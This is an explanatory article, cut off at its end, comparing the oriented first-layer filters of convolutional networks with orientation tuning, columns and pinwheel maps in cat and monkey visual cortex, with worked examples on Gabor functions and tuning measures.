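# Oriented filters and orientation maps: how the first layer of convolutional networks compares with primate visual cortex

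## Orientation tuning, cortical columns and convolutional layers

A convolutional neural network is a computer model, used mainly for recognising images, whose first layers apply small arrays of learned weights at every position in a picture. When engineers train one on photographs, many of the first layer's arrays usually come to respond to edges, each at a particular angle. Many cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond in a similar way. Neurophysiologists found such cells in cats in the late 1950s, decades before convolutional networks could recognise photographs, and the similarity is now one of the most familiar comparisons between artificial networks and brains.

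The cortex is a folded sheet roughly two millimetres thick. In monkeys, cats and several other mammals, V1 cells at neighbouring points on the sheet mostly respond best to similar angles, and the best angle changes gradually along the surface. An orientation map shows the best angle at every point.

A model can reproduce the orientation tuning of cortical cells without reproducing the orientation map, because a cell's tuning depends on how its inputs connect it to the image, not on where the cell sits. If the cells of V1 were exchanged at random and each kept its own connections, every cell would respond to the same edges as before. No test on single cells would detect the change, but the map would be gone. A close match between the cells of V1 and the weights of a network is therefore, by itself, no evidence about maps.

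### What a convolutional layer computes

A grey-scale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each of them a small array of weights. To apply a filter at one position, the computer lays it over a patch of the same size, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it and adds up the products. A filter for vertical edges can be as small as three pixels by three:

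```
  filter           patch
 -1  0  1         1  1  9
 -1  0  1         1  1  9
 -1  0  1         1  1  9
```

The patch is dark on the left and bright on the right. Each row contributes (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 9) = 8, so the three rows give 24. On a patch of uniform brightness, the negative and positive weights cancel, so the sum is 0 at any brightness. A horizontal edge, with two dark rows above a bright one, also gives 0, because the left and right pixels in each row are equal. A diagonal edge running from bottom left to top right, with the bright side below it, gives 16. Reversing the first patch, so that the bright side is on the left, gives −24. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero, an operation called rectification.

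In symbols, with x for the image, w for the weights of filter k and b for a constant that the network also learns, the response at position (i, j) is

yₖ(i, j) = max(0, bₖ + Σᵤ Σᵥ wₖ(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v))

where u and v run over the rows and columns of the filter. For a colour image the filter has three such arrays, one each for red, green and blue, and the sum runs over all three.

The computer repeats this at every position with the same weights. This weight sharing makes the layer convolutional. One filter at one image position is a unit, the model's nearest counterpart to a neuron. The full grid of responses from one filter is a channel, a word also used for the filter's index in the layer. On an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a 3 × 3 filter fits in 98 × 98 = 9,604 positions, so its channel has 9,604 units that share nine weights. A layer with 64 such filters has 614,656 units but only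 576 weights, not counting the constants. If every unit learned its own weights, the layer would have about 5.5 million weights.

The distance between two units in the same channel is the distance between their patches in the image. Channels themselves have no distance between them because the channel index is a storage label, so channel 7 is no nearer to channel 8 than to channel 50.

### The Gabor function

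Nine weights make a crude edge detector. For smoother oriented filters, and for V1 cells, researchers commonly use the Gabor function, which multiplies a sinusoidal grating by a Gaussian envelope, a bell-shaped bump that fades towards zero away from its centre:

g(x, y) = A · exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The coordinates x and y measure distance to the right of the filter's centre and above it, and x′ and y′ are the coordinates along axes rotated by θ. The grating varies only along x′, so θ is the direction across the stripes. The stripes run at θ + 90°, so they are vertical when θ = 0. Some papers report θ as the filter's orientation and others report θ + 90°, so it is worth checking which angle each one uses before comparing them.

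The wavelength λ is the distance from one bright stripe to the next, and σ sets the width of the envelope across the stripes. When σ is small relative to λ, only one or two stripes are visible before the pattern fades. A larger ratio of σ to λ adds stripes and makes the filter more selective for their spacing. Along the stripes the envelope has width σ/γ, so γ = 0.5 gives a patch twice as long as it is wide. Longer stripes make the filter more sensitive to small rotations. The phase φ shifts the grating beneath the envelope. At φ = 0 a bright stripe lies in the centre between dark flanks, which suits a thin bright line. At φ = −90° the left half is dark and the right half is bright, which suits an edge. The amplitude A scales the whole filter.

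The hand-made filter is a special case of the formula. With θ = 0, λ = 4, φ = −90°, A = 1 and an envelope so wide that it is practically flat, the formula gives −1, 0 and 1 at x = −1, 0 and 1.

### Measuring a preferred orientation

An orientation tuning curve plots the response of a cell or a unit to bars, edges or gratings shown at a series of angles. In *Cortical Maps*, a review of how sensory areas are organised, Bednar and Wilson (2015) define a neuron's preference as the stimulus value that gives the largest response, and its selectivity as the ratio of that response to the mean response to the other values.

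Choosing the orientation with the largest response gives only a coarse estimate of a cell's preference when the experiment tests few angles, since four test orientations allow only four possible answers. The usual remedy is to combine all the responses, but ordinary averaging can fail because a bar rotated by 180° looks the same. If a cell responds equally at 10° and 170°, both close to horizontal, the average is 90°, which is vertical. Doubling the angles first fixes this, because they become 20° and 340°, on either side of 0°, and their vector sum points to 0°.

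The general recipe treats each response as an arrow. If the response to orientation αₖ is rₖ, the arrow has length rₖ and points in the direction 2αₖ. Adding the arrows gives

X = Σ rₖ cos 2αₖ, Y = Σ rₖ sin 2αₖ

The preferred orientation is half the angle of the total arrow (X, Y). The arrow's length divided by the sum of all the responses measures orientation selectivity, from 0 for a cell that responds equally to all orientations to 1 for a cell that responds to only one.

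As an example, a cell might fire 20, 16, 4 and 4 times a second for bars at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. The doubled angles are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so the arrows point right, up, left and down, giving X = 20 − 4 = 16 and Y = 16 − 4 = 12. The total arrow has length 20 and direction 36.9°, so the preferred orientation is about 18°, between the two strongest responses. The largest-response rule would have given 0°. The selectivity is 20/44, or 0.45. The same cell would score 20/8 = 2.5 by the ratio in Bednar and Wilson, so selectivity figures from different papers are comparable only if the measure is the same.

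The same method works on the 3 × 3 filter. For edges at the same four angles, each with its bright side on whichever side gives the larger response, the responses are 0, 16, 24 and 16. Then X = −24 and Y = 0, so the arrow points to 180° and the preferred orientation is 90° (vertical), with a selectivity of 0.43. The method also works for whole areas of cortex. Rankin and Chavane (2017), in *Neural field model to reconcile structure with function in primary visual cortex*, show a map of cat V1 in which colour represents the preferred orientation and the strength of the colour represents the selectivity, both calculated by vector averaging over four stimuli.

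### Electrode tracks in cat and monkey

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered oriented cells by accident in 1958. They were recording from single cells in V1 of anaesthetised cats at Johns Hopkins University, showing the eye small light and dark spots because spots had worked well on retinal cells. One cell barely responded for hours. Then, as they slid in a glass slide carrying a black dot, it "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel (1981) recalls in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it fired only when the shadow lay within a narrow range of angles.

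*Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) describes 303 cells from forty cats. Hubel and Wiesel mapped each cell's receptive field, the region of the retina or visual field where light changes the cell's firing, and classed 233 of the cells as simple. A simple cell's field has excitatory regions, where light raises the firing rate, beside inhibitory regions, where light lowers it, and the boundaries between them are straight and parallel. Some fields had a narrow centre between two flanks and others had just two adjacent regions, patterns that a Gabor function produces at different phases. Turning a slit of light more than 5–10° from its best angle usually cut the response sharply or abolished it. Light over the whole field had little or no effect, as did a line at right angles to the best one. The excitatory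 and inhibitory effects cancel in both cases, as do the positive and negative parts of the small edge filter, which gives zero.

Hubel and Wiesel called the other 70 cells complex. These cells also responded to a line at one angle, but the line could fall anywhere in the receptive field. Like a simple cell, a first-layer unit in a convolutional network is sensitive to position, so moving an edge by a pixel or two changes its response.

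Hubel suggests that a simple cell could collect signals from cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus (the relay between eye and cortex) whose small round fields lie along a straight line. A complex cell could then collect signals from many simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions. In 1981 Hubel still considered the actual circuit unknown. Later recordings cited in *Statistics and geometry of orientation selectivity in primary visual cortex* (Sadeh and Rotter, 2013) support the first step by showing the predicted match between the fields of simple cells and those of the geniculate cells feeding them.

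To find out how the cells were arranged, Hubel and Wiesel needed to know exactly where each one was. They burned small marks into the tissue with the electrode, then sliced the brain and reconstructed the electrode's path under a microscope. Vernon Mountcastle had already reported in 1957 that cells in the touch area of the cortex are grouped in vertical columns with shared properties. Mountcastle once walked in while Hubel and Wiesel were recording from three visual cells at the same time. All three responded best to the same orientation, but Hubel admits that nobody in the room saw what this implied.

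Hubel and Wiesel found evidence for orientation columns in the cat by comparing electrode tracks that entered the cortex at different angles. Preferred orientation never changed in four tracks that were perpendicular or nearly perpendicular to the surface, but it changed several times in every slanted track. In one animal, a track that began nearly perpendicular passed through three orientations, while a more slanted track next to it passed through nine. Cells with the same preference are stacked at right angles to the surface in groups called orientation columns, so an electrode going straight down stays within one group while a slanted one crosses several. Four perpendicular tracks is a small number, because the cat's cortex curves so strongly at the recording sites that they were hard to make. However, 90 of the 303 cells were recorded simultaneously in pairs or triples, and the cells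 in each set always shared a preferred orientation.

In the cat electrode tracks of 1962, preferred orientation changed unpredictably from one group of cells to the next, sometimes by a barely detectable amount and sometimes by as much as 45–90°, so the results did not yet show a smooth map. The 1962 paper concludes that the cortex is divided into discrete regions about half a millimetre wide at the surface.

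In *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) report on 422 cells from sixteen macaques and six spider monkeys. Orientation tuning was sharper than in the cat. They could usually specify a cell's best angle to within 5–10°, compared with 10–15° in their earlier cat work. But many recordings in layer IV, the middle layer where most of the geniculate fibres end, showed round receptive fields with no orientation preference.

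In one famous slanted electrode track in a spider monkey, the preferred orientation turned anticlockwise in small steps as the electrode advanced. It had turned a full 180° after eighteen steps and continued for another 45°, then reversed and turned clockwise through almost 360° before apparently reversing again near the end. The track contained 52 shifts, ranging from about 6° to about 20°. The average was 13° for every 40 micrometres of electrode travel, which at that slant corresponded to 20 micrometres along the surface.

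Hubel later gave rounder figures for the same track, 10° for every 50 micrometres, with the electrode at about 45° to the surface instead of 30° from the perpendicular. The preferred orientation repeats after a half-turn, which takes a little under 0.3 mm along the surface at the 1968 rate and about 0.6 mm at the lecture's rate. Hubel's summary for monkeys in general gives a slower rate than either, 180–360° over 1–2 mm, so a single track is a poor guide to the spacing of a map.

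It changed the idea of a column. If each step covers 20 micrometres, a column is only one or a few cells wide, and it is hard to say how a row of such columns would differ from a continuous change. Hubel and Wiesel inferred that the columns were thin parallel sheets standing on edge, and that pillars were unlikely. Hubel writes that for years they nevertheless thought regular sequences were rare. They came to see them as the rule only around the mid-1970s, when they began inserting electrodes at a steep slant or almost parallel to the surface. Between reversals, the graph of orientation against distance was nearly straight, and Hubel calculated a linear correlation of 0.998 for one such graph.

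Hubel calls a complete set of orientation columns, covering 180°, a hypercolumn. The orientation at which the set begins is arbitrary. The concept is useful because the visual field is also mapped across V1. Moving an electrode about 2 mm along the surface reaches cells whose receptive fields cover an entirely new part of the scene, and over that distance the preferred orientation goes through at least one full cycle. A block of cortex one or two millimetres across therefore contains cells for every orientation at one place in the visual field, and the next block does the same for the next place.

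A convolutional layer has something very like a hypercolumn, since it applies its whole set of filters at every image position. Hubel suggests that development need only specify one small block of tissue and then make a thousand or so copies, which resembles weight sharing. But the layer's copies are exact and evenly spaced, whereas a millimetre of monkey V1 covers about a sixth of a degree of the visual field at the centre of gaze and about six degrees in the far periphery. A more important difference is that the orientations within a hypercolumn are arranged in order along the tissue, while the channels at an image position have no spatial order.

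Hubel also suggested why this order might be useful. In the proposed wiring, simple and complex cells with the same orientation need to be connected, and most connections in the cortex are short, so packing those cells together saves wiring. This explains the columns more readily than the exact pattern they make. More than thirty years later, Bednar and Wilson still regard it as unknown whether the smoothly varying pattern has any function.

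### Imaging the map

An electrode samples the cortex along a line. Mapping a few square millimetres of cat cortex took 50–100 penetrations of 10–15 minutes each, or about eight to 25 hours of recording, and experimenters still had to guess at what lay between the penetrations. In optical imaging, a camera films the exposed surface of the brain while the animal views gratings at one orientation. Active tissue changes slightly in brightness, either because a dye applied to the cortex responds to the cells' voltage or because the tissue itself reflects light differently. After the animal has viewed several orientations, each pixel has its own tuning curve, and the sum over doubled angles gives the pixel's preferred orientation.

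In 1986, Blasdel and Salama published such images of monkey V1, made with a voltage-sensitive dye. Bonhoeffer and Grinvald published images from the cat in 1991. In their review of how the maps develop, *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat these two papers as the definitive evidence that preferred orientation varies smoothly across the surface. The images also corrected Hubel and Wiesel's geometry of parallel sheets. The bands of equal preference run parallel only in some places, called linear zones. Elsewhere they converge on points like the spokes of a wheel.

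These points are pinwheels. Sadeh and Rotter define a pinwheel centre as a singularity around which every orientation appears once, in either clockwise or anticlockwise order. On a small circle around an idealised centre, the cells to the east might prefer 0°, those to the north 45°, those to the west 90° and those to the south 135°. Over the full 360° circle, the preferred orientation turns through 180°, and because 180° is the same orientation as 0°, there is no jump where the circle closes. The map stops being smooth at the centre, where no single orientation would fit with all the neighbours.

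Each orientation must appear only once around a pinwheel. Sadeh and Rotter discuss an early geometric model by Valentino Braitenberg, in which each hypercolumn surrounds a central cluster of inhibitory cells that suppress responses at right angles to the best one. In this model, each orientation appears twice around the centre, which no experimental pinwheel shows. Braitenberg answered that the observed pinwheels lie between the hypercolumns instead of at their centres. According to Sadeh and Rotter, that fits badly with where pinwheels fall relative to another set of V1 columns, which group cells by the eye that drives them more strongly.

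Bednar and Wilson suggest that pinwheels are a compromise required to spread a repeating quantity, such as orientation, evenly and continuously over a flat surface.

The two-dimensional map helps explain the old electrode recordings. In 1981 Hubel did not know how to interpret the reversals, which occurred about once a millimetre at no particular orientation. Curved contours on the map are enough to produce them, because a straight track that enters a band of equal preference, runs briefly along it and leaves on the same side will record the orientation turning one way and then back. The map also accounts for sudden large jumps in orientation. *Distortions of visuotopic map match orientation singularities in primary visual cortex* (1997) describes it as smooth over extended regions, with point singularities and with fractures, which are lines where the preference changes abruptly. The paper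 also reports that, in the cat, receptive field position changes fastest across the cortex where orientation preference changes fastest, so the map of the visual field is distorted to match the orientation map.

Imaging also gave a better estimate of the map's scale. The column spacing, Λ, is the typical distance across the cortex after which the same preferred orientation recurs. It is unrelated to the λ of the Gabor function, which is a distance in the image. Rankin and Chavane put the column spacing at around 0.5–1 mm. The map repeats only approximately, and pinwheel density is measured separately.

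Optical imaging could not show how cells were arranged at the centres of pinwheels, because each pixel pools the signals of many cells. If equal numbers of sharply selective cells with preferences of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° lie beneath a pixel, the arrows representing their preferences cancel, and the pixel appears to have no selectivity. A jumble of well-tuned cells at the centre would therefore look the same as an orderly pinwheel too small for the camera to resolve. Electrode recordings had shown sharply selective cells near pinwheel centres, which ruled out the idea that tuning disappears there, but they could not settle how those cells were arranged.

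Two-photon imaging can distinguish individual cells. Experimenters load the cells with a dye that brightens when calcium enters an active cell, then scan the tissue with a finely focused laser. Bednar and Wilson reproduce maps that Ohki and colleagues made this way in 2005 and 2006. In the cat, cells with different preferences stay in their own sectors up to the centre of the pinwheel, and the pinwheel has the same form at each depth the microscope could reach, consistent with the recordings from perpendicular electrode tracks. The single-cell maps agree with the coarser optical maps, so blurring did not cause the smoothness of the optical maps. In rat V1, selective cells imaged with the same method have a salt-and-pepper arrangement, with unrelated preferences side by side. For primates, Zhao and colleagues include a large macaque map at single-cell resolution among their examples of pinwheel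 organisation.

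## What filters trained networks learn in the first layer

The best-known picture of learned orientation tuning shows the first-layer filters of AlexNet. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest with this network, which learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes from more than a million labelled examples. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in red, green and blue, so each filter has 363 weights and the layer has 34,848. The weights start out random. After training, many filters are gratings, with several parallel stripes at one angle. Others have a single border between light and dark, and some are soft blobs of colour with no orientation.

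In *GaborNet*, Alekseev and Bobe (2019) reproduce all 96 filters to support their design, a network whose first layer can learn only the parameters of Gabor functions. They describe first layers trained on real photographs as mostly Gabor-like, a judgement made by eye that later measurements only partly support.

### Other networks and smaller filters

*Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pearce, Foong and Brintrup, 2020) shows first-layer filters learned by LeNet, an early network for reading digits, and by VGG and ResNet, two deeper successors of AlexNet. The filters vary in size and were learned from several image sets, but they all look very different from the noise they started as. Pearce and colleagues also tried starting a network with random Gabor functions instead of noise. In small networks with 16 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, this change and a similar one to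 the last layer gave small but consistent gains in training speed and accuracy. In a test on handwritten digits, most of the benefit came from the Gabor functions.

VGG's filters are only 3 × 3 pixels, which is too small to show a full Gabor shape. The finest stripes possible on a pixel grid repeat every two pixels, so at most one and a half cycles fit across the filter. Fitting a Gabor function to such a filter would also reveal little. The function has eight adjustable parameters (A, θ, λ, σ, γ, φ and the two coordinates of its centre), and a grey-scale 3 × 3 filter has only nine weights, so a close fit is easy to get. A close fit is much more informative for an 11 × 11 filter, which has 121 weights per colour.

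Networks with small filters build larger patterns by stacking layers. In VGG-19, which has 19 layers of weights, a first-layer unit responds to an area three pixels wide, and a unit in the fifth convolutional layer responds to one 24 pixels wide. To find Gabor-like tuning in such a network, researchers have to show it gratings and record the responses, as physiologists do with cells, because the tuning is not visible in the first-layer weights.

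### How well Gabor functions fit

For larger filters, a program can adjust the Gabor function's eight numbers to match the learned filter as closely as possible, then correlate the two pixel by pixel. Bertoni, Citti and Sarti (2019) did this in *LGN-CNN* for 64 filters of 11 × 11 pixels from a small network trained on grey-scale photographs. The mean correlation was 0.72, so the Gabor functions captured roughly half of the variation in the weights (the square of the correlation). The network learned from only 5,000 photographs, each rotated to five random angles, and a larger image set might have given cleaner filters.

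Bertoni and colleagues then put a single 7 × 7 filter in front of this layer to represent the lateral geniculate nucleus, whose cells have round receptive fields with a centre and an opposing surround. The filter took on that shape during training, although the training objective did not require it, and the mean correlation in the next layer rose to 0.94. The two correlations are not strictly comparable, because the Gabor functions in the modified network were fitted to the combined effect of both layers. Combining the layers can smooth out irregularities between pixels, which may explain some of the improvement.

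Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, used the same idea in a deeper network with 7 × 7 filters, trained on a different set of small photographs. The layer held both oriented and round filters when the network was trained without the added filter. The round ones disappeared when it was included, presumably because it already performed their function. Some of the remaining filters had shapes too complicated for a Gabor function to fit, and the mean correlation of 0.93 between filters and their Gabor fits covers only the 48 best-fitting filters of the 64.

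### Agreement between training runs

A network trained again from different random weights might learn a different set of filters. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks on ImageNet, each from a different random start, using AlexNet's design without its split across two processors. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

Channel numbering is arbitrary, so Li and colleagues matched channels by their responses. They recorded each channel's responses to the ImageNet validation images at all positions. For each channel in one network, they then looked for the channel in another network whose responses correlated most strongly with its own.

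In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations of about 0.3. Among the convolutional layers, the average correlation was highest in the first and lowest in the fourth. Training thus produces much of the first-layer set reliably, but each network also has some filters without a close counterpart in the other. When Li and colleagues allowed each filter only one partner, some pairs became much worse. They suggest that two networks can have different numbers of filters for the same family of patterns. If one has six and the other has five, the sixth filter has to be paired with an almost unrelated one.

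### Comparison with receptive fields in macaque V1

Most comparisons with the cortex use measurements that Dario Ringach published in 2002. Ringach fitted Gabor functions to the receptive fields of simple cells in macaque V1 and described each field's shape with two numbers:

nₓ = σ/λ, n_y = σ/(γλ)

The numbers nₓ and n_y are the envelope's width across the stripes and its length along them, both measured in wavelengths. A filter with λ = 8 pixels, σ = 4 pixels and γ = 0.5 has nₓ = 0.5 and n_y = 1. Because the pixels cancel, the same two numbers can describe a filter in a network and a cell in a monkey. A round blob with hardly any stripes has both numbers near zero.

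*Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* reports that the points in Ringach's data lie close to a single curve, which runs from unoriented fields near zero to long fields with several stripes. The paper's own recordings from cats agree with the lower part of the curve, but the points scatter beyond that part and few cells reach the far end. The difference may be due to the species or to the stimuli, since the cats saw natural images and Ringach's monkeys saw gratings.

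The bandwidth of a Gabor filter follows from nₓ. The response to gratings falls to half at 0.187/σ above and below the preferred frequency, so the bandwidth in octaves (doublings of frequency) is

B = log₂[(nₓ + 0.187) / (nₓ − 0.187)]

*The statistics of how natural images drive the responses of neurons* gives frequency bandwidths of 0.8 to 2.4 octaves for simple cells, with a median of 1.5. By the formula, these correspond to nₓ between about 0.69 and 0.28, with 0.39 at the median, so the filters have only one or two stripes. A filter with nₓ = 1 has a bandwidth of 0.55 octaves, which is below this range. The same paper gives a median orientation bandwidth of 42°. If that is the full width at half height, a Gabor filter needs n_y of about 0.5 to match it.

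Ordinary training for object recognition tends to give filters with too many stripes. In *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023) found that the 64 first-layer filters of a widely used version of AlexNet tended towards high frequencies and narrow bandwidths. The unmodified network of Bertoni and colleagues departs from the macaque in a similar way. Its filters are often wider across the stripes than along them, whereas the macaque fields are longer along the stripes. The added filter in front reversed this and brought the network close to the macaque data. However, the comparison depends on the slopes of lines drawn through the points, and the unmodified network's points come from poor Gabor fits.

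A model of V1 should probably have some round filters, so their disappearance is not clearly an improvement. Ringach's sample includes round fields, and Hubel and Wiesel found many cells without orientation preference in layer IV of monkey V1.

The filters also differ from the cells in phase. In macaque cells, phases cluster around 0°, which suits lines, and 90°, which suits edges. None of the AlexNet versions that Parthasarathy and colleagues tested reproduces this distribution exactly.

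Absolute spatial frequencies are harder to compare, because a network's images have a size in pixels but not in degrees of the visual field. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, assumed that an image spans 6.4°. They showed two ResNets Gabor patches in 1,000 combinations of orientation, frequency and phase. In the layer that best predicted V1 recordings, which was not the first, many units preferred the highest frequency tested, 8.75 cycles per degree, at which the stripes are four pixels apart. Few macaque cells at the centre of gaze prefer frequencies that high.

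Colour is the weakest part of the comparison. Colour blobs are among the most conspicuous filters in AlexNet, but Parthasarathy and colleagues converted the filters to grey before fitting them, and both of Bertoni's networks received only grey images. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how strongly the layers of a ResNet respond to small changes of hue. The response was strongest for hues that are common in ImageNet, and its peaks roughly matched those of human colour perception. But the study compared whole layers with people's ability to tell hues apart, so it doesn't show whether single colour filters resemble single cells.

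V1 also has more cells that prefer horizontal or vertical than oblique orientations, as *Asymmetric stimulus representations bias visual perceptual learning* notes. The 48 filters that Bertoni and colleagues analysed in 2021 cover the orientations fairly evenly, although 48 is a small sample. Benjamin and colleagues did find a bias when they turned a Gabor patch by a small angle and measured how much a layer's responses changed. In two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which works largely without convolution, the responses changed most near horizontal and vertical, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. The two results are compatible because a layer's sensitivity depends on how sharply its units are tuned as well as on how many prefer each angle.

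### The layer that best predicts V1 responses

Another way to compare a network with V1 is to use the network to predict how recorded cells respond to new images. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, recorded from two awake macaques viewing natural images and textures made from those images. They kept 166 neurons with reliable responses. They fitted a weighted sum of the responses in one layer of VGG-19 to each neuron's responses, then tested the prediction on held-out images. The score is the share of variance explained after setting aside the variation between repeated showings of the same image.

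| Basis of the prediction | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| One linear filter per neuron, then a nonlinearity | 16.3% |
| VGG-19, first layer | 31% |
| One-layer network fitted to the recordings | 34.5% |
| Bank of hand-made Gabor filters | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network fitted to the recordings | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth convolutional layer | 51.6% |

The fifth convolutional layer did best and the first did poorly, partly because their units cover different amounts of the visual field. At the scale Cadena and colleagues used, a first-layer unit covers less than a tenth of a degree, while a fifth-layer unit covers 0.68°, about as much as the recorded cells. When they enlarged or shrank the images, the best layer shifted towards the one whose units matched the cells in size. The fifth layer at the original scale still did best overall, but the fourth came close with smaller images, so the exact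 depth matters less than it appears to from the ranking.

Size is only part of the explanation. A one-layer network fitted directly to the recordings scored 34.5%, and the hand-made Gabor bank scored 11 percentage points higher. The bank includes terms that combine pairs of filters to imitate complex cells, which a single layer of filters cannot do. The deeper layers also captured something the Gabor bank missed. Cadena and colleagues could not link this advantage to sharp tuning or to the difference between simple and complex cells, and suspect a general process such as neighbouring cells scaling each other's responses.

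Later work has mostly used intermediate layers. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* still uses the fifth layer of VGG-19 as its benchmark on these recordings. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) reports the same pattern with a different network, InceptionV3, and different recordings. The fifth convolutional layer, whose units have receptive fields 23 pixels wide, again predicted V1 best, and deeper layers did worse. The same layer also gave the best predictions for V4, an area further along the visual pathway.

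A test with AlexNet gives a less favourable result for learned filters. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to 450 images of textures and matched noise, using the best layer of each network. A hand-made set of filters with five sizes and four orientations, again with terms for simple and complex cells, gave clearly better predictions than every learned model. In Cadena's data, the learned features had predicted better. The two tests differ in the network, the images and the fitting method, so neither ranking can safely be generalised. Across the many networks that Parthasarathy and colleagues compared, accuracy at object recognition on ImageNet had no positive correlation with success in predicting V1.

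### Conditions that change the filters

A network can learn oriented filters without labels. Parthasarathy and colleagues trained AlexNet's first layer on its own, with no labels and no signal from later layers. They cut small patches from photographs and made two versions of each, slightly shifted, rescaled and altered in contrast. The objective rewarded similar outputs for the two versions and penalised redundancy among the outputs. The layer learned oriented filters at several scales. Compared with the supervised filters, they had a more realistic number of stripes, their phases were closer to the two clusters in the macaque, and their values of nₓ and n_y matched Ringach's data more closely, apart from some outliers.

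Adversarial training, in which the network learns to correctly classify images that have been slightly altered to mislead it, also reduces the excess of fine stripes. It gives AlexNet more low-frequency filters and fewer small unoriented ones than ordinary supervised training does. Kong and colleagues found a similar shift in ResNets. On a scale where higher values mean a better match to the macaque's range of frequencies, adversarial training raised ResNet-50 from 0.763 to 0.817 and ResNet-18 from 0.771 to 0.790. The spread between repeated simulations was 0.03 to 0.04, so the gain for ResNet-18 is hardly distinguishable from chance. The adversarially trained networks still had too many high-frequency units.

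In the V1 test by Yerxa and colleagues, an AlexNet with ordinary supervised training did only modestly better than one with random weights, while adversarial training gave a larger improvement. The random network did well partly because each prediction could use so many units. When the number of units per prediction was limited, the trained networks' lead grew, and the random network came closer to the supervised one only when hundreds of units were allowed.

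The number of filters also affects their shape. With one filter in the added front layer, Bertoni and colleagues got a round filter. With two, they got one round filter with a bright centre and another with a dark centre. None of these filters was oriented, even though the photographs were full of contours. The single filter was round whether or not the training images were rotated. Its correlation with a perfectly symmetrical version of itself was 0.97 with rotation and 0.94 without.

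Benjamin and colleagues tested how far the training images determine the bias towards horizontal and vertical by training networks on ImageNet with every picture rotated by 45°. The networks became less sensitive near horizontal and vertical and more sensitive near the diagonals. Shifting all the hues by 90° similarly moved the peaks of colour sensitivity. In a related experiment, *But Still It Moves* found that units in MotionNet, a network trained to judge movement, preferred some directions of motion to others even though all directions were equally common in training. The paper traced this preference to the structure of the still images by retraining the network on photographs rotated by 45° and on moving dots with restricted orientations. That result concerns directions of motion, so it is only indirect evidence about orientation tuning.

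However, the networks that Benjamin and colleagues trained on rotated images still had some extra sensitivity near horizontal and vertical, so the pattern of sensitivity had not simply turned by 45°. They traced part of this to pooling, the step that merges the responses of neighbouring units. When the pooled regions overlap on a square grid, as they do in AlexNet, the grid itself makes the network more sensitive to horizontal and vertical, whatever the images contain.

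## Why training produces oriented filters

In the 1990s, two groups obtained oriented filters by looking for an efficient way to describe small patches of natural scenes. Their work explains why oriented edges describe photographs efficiently, but it does not fully explain the filters of a network trained to recognise objects, because that network's objective does not reward efficient description.

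### Sparse coding

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, modelled an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are patterns the same size as the patch:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The basis functions φᵢ are the same for every patch, while the coefficients aᵢ change from one patch to the next. Learning minimises

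E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + β Σᵢ S(aᵢ/s)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second is a penalty on the coefficients, with β setting its weight and s its scale. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for the function S, with similar results. All three give a lower penalty when the activity is concentrated in a few coefficients than when it is spread over many. For example, the coefficient pairs (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have the same sum of squares, but with S = |x| and s = 1, the penalty is 2 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second.

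Suppose the edge of a tree trunk crosses an image patch. If the basis functions are single pixels, the code needs a coefficient for almost every pixel. If they are gratings that fill the patch, it needs many of them, with phases aligned so that they reinforce each other at the edge and cancel elsewhere. An edge-shaped function at the right place and angle represents most of the pattern with one coefficient. Since real contours bend and break off, a short edge will fit more patches than a long one.

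Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, using about 400,000 presentations. Apart from some low-frequency functions, nearly all became oriented, selective for spatial scale and localised, meaning that their weights were large only in a small part of the patch. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves and their length-to-width ratio was 1.3, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2 for simple cells.

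The edges in the learned code come from the photographs, not from a bias toward edges in the sparseness penalty. When Olshausen and Field trained the algorithm on artificial images made by adding up a few isolated pixels, it learned single pixels. It learned gratings from sums of a few gratings, and Gabor functions from sums of a few Gabor functions.

Oriented filters do not come from the correlations between pairs of pixels. Principal component analysis, which finds the orthogonal patterns that capture the most variance, uses only those correlations, and on natural image patches it gives patterns that extend across the whole patch. The first few look oriented, but Olshausen and Field got patterns that looked the same from noise with no edges, which matched the photographs' strength at each spatial frequency but had random phases. Oriented functions also appeared in their sparse-coding experiment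 even though they had first whitened the photographs, which evens out the strengths of most frequencies and removes much of the pairwise correlation.

### Independent components

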